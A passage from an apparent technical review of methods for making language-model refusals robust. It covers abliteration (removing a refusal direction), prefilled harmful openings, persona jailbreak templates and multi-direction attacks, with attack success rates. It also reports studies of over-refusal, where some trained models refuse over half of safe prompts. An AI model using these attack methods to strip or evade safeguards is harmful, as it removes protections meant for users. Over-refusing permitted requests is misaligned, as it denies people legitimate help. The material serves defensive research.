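Recovery examples alter the text of the answer. DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues' method, also alters the model's activations by randomly deleting the refusal direction during training. Xie and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts made activations less similar to the refusal direction, so deleting it imitates that effect without anyone having to write jailbreaks.

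They calculate the direction r once, before training. During training, the activation h at each layer and token becomes

h − QM(h·r)r

where Q and M are random switches, one for the layer and one for the token, and each is on with probability p. With p = 0.5, the deletion affects about a quarter of the layer and token combinations at a time. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it has to learn to do so from whatever signal remains. The data consists of 2,000 harmful requests, some with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal.

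The choice of p matters a great deal, as these results for Llama-3-8B show. The first row is training with recovery examples alone.

| Deletion probability p | ASR, code completion | ASR, optimised prompts | ASR, direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
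| 0.7 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Light deletion nearly eliminated the code failures but barely helped the model refuse when the direction was fully removed. A model can therefore resist an unfamiliar kind of request without passing that more extreme internal test. A team worried mainly about what users type could choose p = 0.3 and get less over-refusal, although optimised prompts would still work about a fifth of the time.

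Including harmful openings in the training data helps against optimised prompts as well as attacks that supply the start of the answer. Without the harmful openings in its training data, DeepRefusal had an attack success rate of 50.0% on optimised prompts, compared with 2.0% for the full method.

The method worked less well in some models. In Mistral-7B, ASR on code was still 73.5%, close to the 77.5% for ordinary refusal training. In Llama-2-7B, removing the refusal direction still produced an ASR of 36.9%. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, though ordinary refusal training alone lowered it to 6.27. Varying the model's internal state is promising, but a team would have to test the method on its own model and tune p before relying on it.

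### Keeping the decision early

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, takes the opposite approach and makes the model decide at the start whether to refuse. If the start of an answer largely determines the rest, an explicit decision there can guide the reply. Before each reply, the model writes one line about the user's intent and another containing either COMPLY or REFUSE.

This makes the reward for reinforcement learning simple. Each training conversation has a known label, harmful or benign, so no other model has to judge the answer. The model gets a reward of 1 if its last decision matches the label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Requiring a reply stops the model from getting the reward by outputting only a label. The training uses equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations, with form and length matched so that neither predicts the label.

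The harmful conversations spread a request over several messages, each of which may look innocent. The table gives the share of safe replies, both averaged over five multi-turn tests and on MHJ, a set of attacks written by people. XSB is the set of safe prompts from *Beyond Over-Refusal*.

| Model | Version | Safe, average | Safe, MHJ | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
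| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format, no training | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Format and training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format, no training | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Format and training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The gain in safety is large, and the training conversations alone don't explain it, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached averages of 75.9% for Llama and 59.9% for Qwen. Refusing more than half of XSB's safe prompts would be a serious problem in most products, though the paper describes the higher over-refusal as a modest drawback. Training on matched benign conversations didn't prevent the models from becoming much more cautious.

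The written decision evidently matters more than the assessment before it. In a version of the method that used another model as the judge, removing the decision line did more damage than any other design change. On MHJ, the resulting model was less safe than the original Llama, even though it still wrote an assessment of the user's intent.

But an explicit decision doesn't replace recovery training. When the researchers forced the model to write REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, a few tokens of that reply undid most of the protection in the untrained versions. The trained Llama resisted short passages much better, but its protection weakened as they got longer, and the trained Qwen was only slightly better than the untrained one. The method assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages. This is reasonable for a hosted chat service that doesn't accept prefilled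 answers, but if a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can insert the start of a harmful reply after the decision.

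## Varying the wording and length of refusals

Most of the datasets described so far vary the requests or where the refusal begins, but keep the refusals themselves much the same. WildJailbreak, for example, gives each rewritten request the same refusal as the direct request it came from. Varying only the refusals tests whether uniform ones lead the model to learn a narrow internal mechanism that is easy to remove. There is some evidence that they do, mostly from small models. Results are more mixed on whether varied refusals also help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

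### What the first token of a refusal teaches

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the refusal direction back to the first token of the refusals used in training. Let h be the model's last-layer activation just before it writes the first token of its answer. The model scores each possible token k by comparing h with that token's output vector wₖ, and turns the scores into probabilities p(k). If the training refusal starts with token r, the loss on that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is

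Σₖ p(k) wₖ − w_r

A step against this gradient moves h towards w_r and away from the average of the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt towards the same vector. The average can still differ between prompts, but only slightly if the model makes similar predictions for all of them.

Stable rank measures how concentrated these pushes are. Put the gradients for N prompts in the rows of a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure its size along perpendicular directions, and its stable rank is

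(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If all the rows lie along one direction, the stable rank is 1. If they spread equally over five directions, it is 5.

Labunets proves a simple result for a matrix that records only the first tokens. Row i has a 1 in the column for the first token of refusal i and zeros everywhere else. Each row has its 1 in only one column, so the squared singular values are just the number of times each token occurs. These counts add up to N, and the stable rank is therefore

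N / (count of the commonest first token)

The table works this out for 80 refusals.

| First tokens of the 80 refusals | Different first tokens | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 80/80 = 1 |
| 60 the same, 20 all different | 21 | 80/60 = 1.33 |
| 16 tokens, used five times each | 16 | 80/5 = 16 |

Adding rare openings hardly helps while one opening dominates. A dataset can have 21 different first tokens and still have a stable rank of only 1.33. Many phrases that look different also count as the same opening, because "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" usually start with the token "I". Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", which would give a stable rank of at most 1/0.961, or about 1.04.

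The result is exact for the first tokens in the data, but not for what the model learns from them, because the gradient also depends on the model's predictions and two different tokens can have similar output vectors. Labunets proves that, under idealised conditions, stable rank changes by at most a factor of κ² as gradients pass back through a layer, where κ measures how unevenly the layer stretches different directions. This bound is loose in practice. A linear approximation of the path from the last layer to a middle one had a κ of about 15 on the directions it used, which allows stable rank to change more than 200-fold, so the case for the theory rests on measurements.

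### Experiments on a one-billion-parameter model

Labunets tested the theory on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one test, Labunets took a single small training step on the first token of an answer, recorded how the prompt's activation changed, and then restored the weights. Steps towards a refusal moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the other way. The changes were concentrated in a few directions, with stable ranks of about 1 to 3 for sets of 60 prompts. This supports the idea that first tokens help create the refusal direction. The match was only partial, however, because at the layer used for removal, the strongest direction in the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

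Another test kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired them with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. The stable rank of the gradients rose as the pool grew, though it levelled off at the last layer. At the middle layer it was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as at the last. The model wasn't trained in this test, so the result shows only that varied openings would push the activations in more varied directions.

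To see whether this matters for safety, Labunets chose nine sets of 80 prompts from WildJailbreak, all of which the model refused. Within each set, the refusals that the dataset pairs with the prompts had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Sets with more first tokens had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction produced a smaller increase in harmful answers, but only a slightly smaller drop in refusals.

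This is weak evidence about wording, because the sets contained different prompts. Prompts whose refusals begin differently may also differ in topic or form, which could spread out their activations. The model's own refusals to these prompts also varied much less than the dataset's.

In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals to 40 harmless chemistry questions that it had initially answered. The refusals in each training set had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, used as evenly as possible. By the formula above, the stable ranks of the first tokens were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are below the number of different first tokens because 40 doesn't divide evenly by 12 or 16.

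Removing one direction can eliminate more refusals in a model that refuses more often, so Labunets compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. At these checkpoints, models trained on more openings had activations with a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when one direction was removed. Labunets also followed two of the models throughout training, and the largest fall in the refusal rate was 0.55 for the model trained on 8 openings and 0.375 for the one trained on 16.

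If those rates come from the 40 training questions, the gap is only seven questions (22 against 15), or about 1.6 standard errors for independent samples. Both rates are also peaks of fluctuating curves. The losses peaked at about the same time as the refusal rate and shrank with further training, so the result depends on the amount of training as well as the number of openings. The trend across five conditions is more convincing than this one comparison.

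The experiment used harmless questions, so it doesn't show how varied openings affect refusals of harmful requests. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on the first token, and later stages of training seem to matter too. Labunets compared the released checkpoints of the same model and found that removing the refusal direction eliminated far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed. The direction barely changed between those stages, so its geometry alone doesn't determine how vulnerable the model is.

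The attack in these tests had an advantage because it computed its direction from the same prompts it was then tested on. But it removed only that one direction, which favours the defence. If varied openings spread refusal over several directions, an attacker can try removing several. Labunets did not test this and thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Longer refusals with an explanation

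Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed much more than the opening of the refusal. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction.) They suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the model's safety training in one direction, so they replaced them with longer ones that contain a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. For example, when asked how to fake email addresses for phishing, the model explains email spoofing, declines to give techniques, and then describes the harm that phishing causes.

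GPT-4o wrote these answers for 4,289 harmful prompts from four public datasets. Abu Shairah and colleagues added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the resulting 10,000 examples. They then removed the refusal direction from the weights of the original and fine-tuned models and tested them on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original, refused before removal | Original, refused after removal | Extended refusals, refused after removal |
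|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The original models' refusal rates fell by 78 to 80 percentage points. The fine-tuned models had refused every question before the removal, and their rates fell by 3 to 9 points.

The removal also damaged the fine-tuned models' other abilities more than the original models'. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the fine-tuned Llama-2's score fell from 46.4 to 41.8 and the smaller fine-tuned Qwen model's from 59.6 to 54.4, while the original models lost only about one point each. Abu Shairah and colleagues see this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with general ability. If so, an attacker who removed refusal would also get a less capable model, which offers some protection.

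Some of the remaining refusals may not be real, because the judge only classified answers as safe or unsafe and could have labelled nonsense or a harmless overview as safe. After the removal, 10.9% of the fine-tuned Llama's answers were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of these as refusals, the model would still have refused at least 81.8% of the questions, compared with 20.7% for the original model.

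A second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3% for the three models. The paper describes the two judges as differing by at most 4 points, but the gap is 7.4 points for the smallest model. Both judges could also share a bias. Feng and colleagues found that a refusal sentence can make guard models miss harmful text in the same answer, and extended refusals train models to put such a sentence in the middle of their answers.

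### What the longer answers changed

The result is large, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause. The extended refusals are longer than ordinary ones, contain different information and come from a different writer. They also put the explicit refusal after an overview, so their first words depend on the topic. This probably makes the openings much more varied by Labunets's measure, and that variety could explain some of the effect.

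Another explanation is that the refusal comes later in the answer. The tester computes the refusal direction from activations on the prompt, before the answer begins. An ordinary model has to be ready to refuse at that point, but a model trained on extended refusals only has to be ready to describe the topic, as it might for a harmless question. The direction may therefore miss much of what makes the model refuse a few sentences later. If so, an attacker might do better by computing the direction from activations within the answer.

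Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the original chat models, not with copies fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts. Extra refusal training alone probably doesn't explain the result, because in Xie and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate after removing the refusal direction was still 83.5% with ordinary refusal training, compared with 92.5% without it. But that experiment used a different model and different data, and Abu Shairah and colleagues could easily have included a matched control.

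Their explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts stay further apart inside the fine-tuned models. In the smaller Qwen model, removing the direction reduced the distance between the two groups' average activations by 37.8% in the original and 13.4% in the fine-tuned version. The Llama figures don't fit this explanation well. After removal, the distance was 83.3 in the original, which refused 20.7% of harmful questions, and 61.0 in the fine-tuned version, which refused 92.7%. Distances in two differently trained models aren't strictly comparable, but a large separation clearly isn't enough to make a model refuse.

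The study didn't measure over-refusal either. All three models refused 100% of harmful questions after fine-tuning, and the harmless data was general Alpaca chat, which has done little to prevent over-refusal in other experiments. Abu Shairah and colleagues also note that the longer refusals could annoy users.

### Later tests and stronger edits

Later work is relevant to these results but does not replicate them. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of SmolLM2-1.7B pretrained on different kinds of safety data. A version trained on safe text plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material refused many harmful prompts, but lost many of those refusals after an edit to the model's internals. Adding refusal dialogues or labels that mark harmful text made the refusals more durable, and the version trained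 with all of these lost the least.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety should not rest on a narrow refusal style. That is plausible, but the study didn't test such a style directly, because none of the six versions used refusal dialogues as its only safety data. The study also used only 50 harmful prompts per model. Its method for finding the direction, as described, first subtracts the average of each group of prompts, which removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that defines the usual refusal direction. This may be why Qwen3, one of the other models tested, lost no refusals.

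Two newer papers propose defences that edit a model's weights. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, cites extended refusals but leaves them out of the comparison. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, compare their method with several kinds of safety training but don't name extended refusals among them. Their tests are still useful here because they include an attacker who keeps looking for more directions after removing the first.

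Their method adds a strong decoy signal to the model, so that an attacker who computes the refusal direction mostly finds the decoy. When the attacker removed one direction from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoy lowered ASR from 85% to 1.8%. But the more persistent attacker raised ASR to 65%, and reached 58% even against the best of the trained defences. A test that removes only one direction can therefore make a defence look far stronger than it is. Neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues tried the more persistent attack.

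Joad and colleagues give another reason to doubt that varied wording is enough. The refusal directions they computed differed mainly in how they made a model refuse. Some led it to stress that it isn't human, others to moralise or say that it didn't understand. When they broke the activations down into smaller features, they found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to certain styles or topics. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals in three models. These models hadn't been trained on deliberately varied refusals, so the result doesn't contradict Labunets. But it shows that refusals can sound different and still depend largely on the same mechanism.

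### Resisting an edit is not recognising harm

Resistance to editing is also a poor measure of a model's judgement, because the decoy method did very well on the one-direction test without teaching the model anything about which requests are harmful. Varied refusals might similarly make the refusal mechanism harder to find while leaving the decision to refuse just as dependent on surface cues.

A model can judge a request harmful without refusing it because, as Zhao and colleagues found, models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They also found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. We would expect this if very different requests all received responses with the same few opening words in training, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this cause.

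*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found the separation in a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, where the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.16. It also compared what refusal depends on in four models. In two, refusal appeared to depend on harm, though the evidence for one of them was only a correlation. In the third, it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Changing the wording of the answers may not change the separation or what refusal depends on.

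The best evidence on recognising harm comes from *Refuse without Refusal*, which kept the 256 harmful requests and the reasons for refusing fixed and changed only the sentence before the reason. One version used the dataset's stock refusals. Another used 15 hand-written refusals in different styles, including formal, brief and sympathetic ones. A third used "Thank you for asking!" every time, and the last had no opening sentence. The table shows over-refusal on harmless requests that look harmful (counting partial or overly cautious answers as refusals) and attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests from AdvBench.

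| Sentence before the reason | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Mistral-7B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| One of 15 varied refusals | 45% | 2% | 37% | 10% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 55% | 2% | 48% | 3% |
| None | 35% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

Varied refusals helped Llama, which answered more harmless requests and no more harmful ones. Mistral also refused fewer harmless requests, but its ASR rose from 1% to 10% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 9% on another. Discrimination, measured by d′ as earlier for DeShortcut-Align, rose from about 1.8 to 2.2 in Llama but fell from about 2.4 to 1.6 in Mistral. These values are rough because the harmful and harmless requests came from different benchmarks, but Mistral seems to have become more likely to answer requests in general, not better at distinguishing harmful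 requests from harmless ones.

Repetition explains only part of the over-refusal. Adding the same thank-you sentence to every answer raised Llama's over-refusal from 35% to 55%, although the sentence has nothing to do with safety. But in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, varied refusals led to more over-refusal (52% and 45%) than the repeated thank-you did (45% and 35%), so an explicit refusal at the start seems to cause some over-refusal however it is worded. In all four models, leaving out the explicit refusal worked better than varying it.

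Moving the stock refusal from the beginning of the answer to the end helped about as much as rewording it. Over-refusal fell from 60% to 44% in Llama and from 48% to 40% in Mistral, and ASR on AdvBench was at most 3% in both. Extended refusals also delay the explicit refusal, so they might reduce over-refusal for that reason alone, even if they all used the same refusing sentence.

*Refuse without Refusal* didn't test removing the refusal direction, and neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues measured over-refusal, so it is still unclear whether the same refusals can both withstand removal of that direction and reduce over-refusal. A team could test this by having one generator write four sets of answers to the same requests: short refusals with one opening, short refusals with many openings, and longer versions of both. The explicit refusal should come at the same point in each set.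 The team would then train a model on each set and check whether it still refuses after one direction is removed and after several are. Separately, the team would count how many pairs of harmful requests and similar harmless ones each model handles correctly.

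## Training on reasons and changing the objective

Most of the refusals described so far contain almost no information about the request. "I can't help with that" is an equally good answer to a question about burglary, phishing or poison, so a model can learn to produce it without learning why any of these requests is harmful. Some researchers conclude that training on bare refusals is not enough, however varied the prompts. They change the answers so that the model also has to learn why it should refuse, or they change the training objective.

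The loss shows why this might help. Suppose the answer to a harmful request x consists of some reasoning z followed by a reply y. The fine-tuning loss is then

−log π(z | x) − log π(y | x, z)

For the filing cabinet, z might include the facts that the documents belong to the office and that the user has no permission to take them. The word "steal" alone doesn't predict those tokens, so the model can lower the first term only by representing more of the request. But the decision to refuse takes up a few tokens among hundreds. If an alarming word predicts that decision as well as it did before, the model can still base the decision on that word and then write a plausible reason to match.

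### Putting reasons into the data

Wang and colleagues, who had argued that refusal training leaves much of a model's safety knowledge unused, make their reasoning data in four steps:

1. They put written guidelines in front of a harmful request and have GPT-4o answer it. The guidelines ask for many reasoning steps along several paths, regular reflection, a safety score between 0 and 1 for the steps so far, and a closing step that bases the reply on those scores.
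2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and Llama Guard 3 checks that the reply refuses. Only answers that pass both checks stay in.
3. They delete the guidelines from the prompt, leaving the original request.
4. They fine-tune the base model on the reasoning and the reply together. In use, software hides the reasoning and shows only the reply.

The deletion is known as context distillation. The model has to learn to reason this way without the instructions that originally produced the reasoning.

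The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for models trained on bare refusals and for models trained on refusals that give reasons. None of the training data contains the last four kinds of request.

| Test requests | 8B, 5,000 bare | 8B, 800 reasoned | 8B, 5,000 reasoned | 70B, 5,000 bare | 70B, 5,000 reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
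| Cipher role-play | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

With 5,000 requests, training on answers with reasons instead of bare refusals lowered average ASR on the four unseen kinds by 45 percentage points in the 8B model and 54 in the 70B model. Both sets of harmful requests came from the same source, and GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers, so neither the topics nor the writer explains the difference. The larger dataset had raised the 8B model's ASR on three of the four unseen kinds when the answers were bare refusals, but it lowered ASR on all four when the answers included reasons.

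Some of the safety gain could come from the model getting better at thinking through prompts in general. With the small dataset, the 8B model scored 8.3% on grade-school mathematics after ordinary refusal training and 66.9% after reasoning training, which suggests that the harmless examples contained reasoning too. With the large dataset, the two scores were close (63.1% and 68.2%), but the safety gap remained.

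After training on reasoning, the 8B model still complied with 22 of the 50 persuasion requests. Two older methods that train the model's activations directly did better on the hardest kinds of request. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 21% to 6% on past-tense requests and from 32% to 26% on persuasion requests, while the activation methods reached 2% on past-tense requests and 2–4% on persuasion. The main experiments also don't measure over-refusal, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from greater caution.

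Wang and colleagues also tried an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Reasoning lowered ASR from 96% to 68% in the 8B model and from 94% to 58% in the 70B model. Most of the attacks that still worked invented a role or a scenario, so the researchers added a guideline about roles to the prompt at test time. The reasoning models' ASR fell to 14% and 4%, while the models trained on bare refusals stayed at 96% and 84%. A model that has learned to reason from guidelines can evidently use a new one. But the researchers wrote this guideline after looking at the attacks it was meant to stop, so the result measures coverage, not transfer, in the terms used earlier.

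### Reasoning that the reply ignores

The ablations add the parts of the guidelines one at a time and measure the attack success rate (ASR) for the 8B model with 800 harmful requests. They show that it isn't enough for the model to write something before it answers.

| Training answers | Direct | Jailbreak templates | Cipher role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusals | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning steps | 2.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
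| Reasoning steps, reflection and scores | 1.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| All of these, with the reply tied to the scores | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Training on reasoning steps alone nearly eliminated the cipher failures but barely reduced failures on jailbreak templates. One example used a template that required two replies, one of them from an unrestricted persona. The model trained only on reasoning steps generated reasoning that described the request as concerning but ended with a plan to provide both replies. The model trained with reflection gave its reasoning the lowest possible safety score, 0.0, and complied anyway. Only the last version refused, after being required to restate its lowest score and act on it.

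### Written policies and fewer examples

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train models to reason about written safety policies before answering. Its training data was private, so other teams have since built open versions.

One of these is AIDSAFE, from *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for teams without a strong reasoning model to copy. A model first separates the harmless intentions in a request from the possibly harmful ones and drafts some reasoning. Two agents, both running Mixtral 8x22B, then take turns correcting and extending the draft based on five safety policies, until they agree or run out of rounds. A final agent removes repetition, deceptive steps and anything that contradicts the policies.

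Two models were fine-tuned on 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones, with a tenth of the data held out for evaluation. For comparison, the same models were trained on the safe answers already in the source datasets. WildChat contains unsafe prompts from real users, and the jailbreak test puts harmful requests into 12 known templates.

| Model and measure | No further training | Existing safe answers | AIDSAFE answers |
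|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ASR on WildChat | 69.0% | 66.5% | 14.1% |
| Mistral-7B, ASR on jailbreaks | 48.9% | 33.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 1.2% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASR on WildChat | 4.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASR on jailbreaks | 27.2% | 40.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | 0.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

Training on the existing answers made Qwen much less safe than it was before, so they are a weak baseline. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to better answers in general and not to the reasons in them. A fairer comparison used reasoning that a single copy of Mixtral wrote. Models trained on it were about as safe as those trained on AIDSAFE data but refused more harmless requests. Deliberation between agents may therefore help mainly by reducing over-refusal, perhaps because incomplete reasoning about a policy tends to stop at the first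 reason to refuse.

A small, carefully chosen dataset can be enough. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 with each request and the policy for its category of harm. GPT-4o then scored the answers for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. They then repeatedly dropped examples from overrepresented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

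Fine-tuning on those 1,000 examples raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40 percentage points across five reasoning models. In the 8B model, ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial requests fell from 46.8% to 7.2%, while the average score on mathematics, code and knowledge tests fell by only 1.1 points. The filter selected for both diversity and reasons, so the safety improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

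In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guard model that writes an explanation before its verdict. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training explanations from each conversation, a list of harm categories and the correct label. A guard trained for 50 passes over 500 random examples had an average F1 of 0.828 on the safety tests, compared with 0.841 for one trained on the full dataset.

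However, a guard trained on the full dataset without explanations scored 0.832, so the explanations added little on these tests even with all the data. The main results don't include a guard trained on 500 examples without explanations, which might also have done well. And 500 random examples from a broad dataset are still fairly varied. The finding is good evidence that a large safety dataset contains many redundant examples, but weaker evidence that explanations make the small one sufficient.

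### Three ways to train on the same problem

Nguyen and colleagues compared reasons with a change of objective. They started from the base versions of three models and trained each by plain fine-tuning on answers, by fine-tuning on reasoning followed by an answer, and by ORPO. In outline, ORPO minimises

−log π(y⁺ | x) − 0.1 log σ( log [ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), with p its average probability per token. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The second is the preference term, which also pushes down the probability of a harmful answer.

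WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 adversarial requests. The StrongREJECT test had 420 prompts, which made harmful requests either directly or in one of six disguises, such as role-play or missing vowels. Over-refusal was measured on the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
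| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
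| Qwen3-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning beat plain fine-tuning on StrongREJECT and on over-refusal in all three models. The difference was most striking in Gemma, where over-refusal was 0.8% with reasoning and 36.0% with plain fine-tuning. On WildJailbreak, reasoning helped only in Gemma, and in Llama the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap. ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, despite the claim in the paper's summary that reasoning gave the strongest reduction.

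ORPO's lead is hard to interpret because ORPO had different training data. The two kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a set of 11,179 prompts from the original BeaverTails data. ORPO therefore seems to have trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts and little or no general chat, even though the paper describes the data as fixed. Phrase matching may also undercount over-refusal in the reasoning models.

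Reasoning had a small effect on WildJailbreak but a large one in *STAR-1*. The reasons in *STAR-1* cite written policies and passed a strict filter, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4o write theirs from a single prompt. *STAR-1* also started from models that already reasoned, and Wang, Tu and colleagues found that such models benefit more from this kind of data than ordinary chat models do.

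### What reasoning changes inside the model

In all three models, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were closer to each other than to the one produced by reasoning training. When Llama and Qwen were trained with plain fine-tuning or ORPO, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the later middle layers and then declined in the layers after that. With reasoning training, it rose gradually through the network, without a sharp peak.

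To find the components that matter for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues replaced a component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one. They measured how much this shifted the model's preference between a refusing and a complying token. A score of 1 means the swap had the same effect as changing the prompt, and a negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal.

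In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning (−0.33). It scored −0.20 after reasoning training and −0.15 after ORPO. After reasoning training, one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately, scored +0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal evenly, while reasoning training made it uneven. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. Reasoning training thus produced a different mechanism in each model, but did not make refusal less concentrated.

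Comparing these mechanisms at the start of the answer may also be misleading. When a model reasons first, whether it refuses may be determined later, as with extended refusals, which could explain the gradual rise.

The paper concludes that none of the three methods met all three goals of spreading refusal over many components, leaving general ability intact and allowing correction by small edits. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma's activations lowered ASR by up to 18.8 points in the reasoning-trained model, compared with 8 in the model with plain fine-tuning. In Llama, the same kind of intervention cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 31.5% to 4.0% in the reasoning-trained model and from 35.5% to zero in the model with plain fine-tuning. Three models of one size aren't enough to show that the goals conflict in principle, and the study didn't include training on preferences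 and reasoning together.

### Rewarding the decision

With reinforcement learning, a model can write its own reasoning instead of copying someone else's. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After light fine-tuning on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, their method, TARS, gives each answer the reward

r = r_format × r_safety for a harmful prompt
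r = r_format × r_help for a harmless one

The format reward is 1 if the answer contains a properly marked block of reasoning and 0 otherwise. The safety reward is 1 if a moderation model gives the final answer a harm score below 0.1 in every category. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the highest score.

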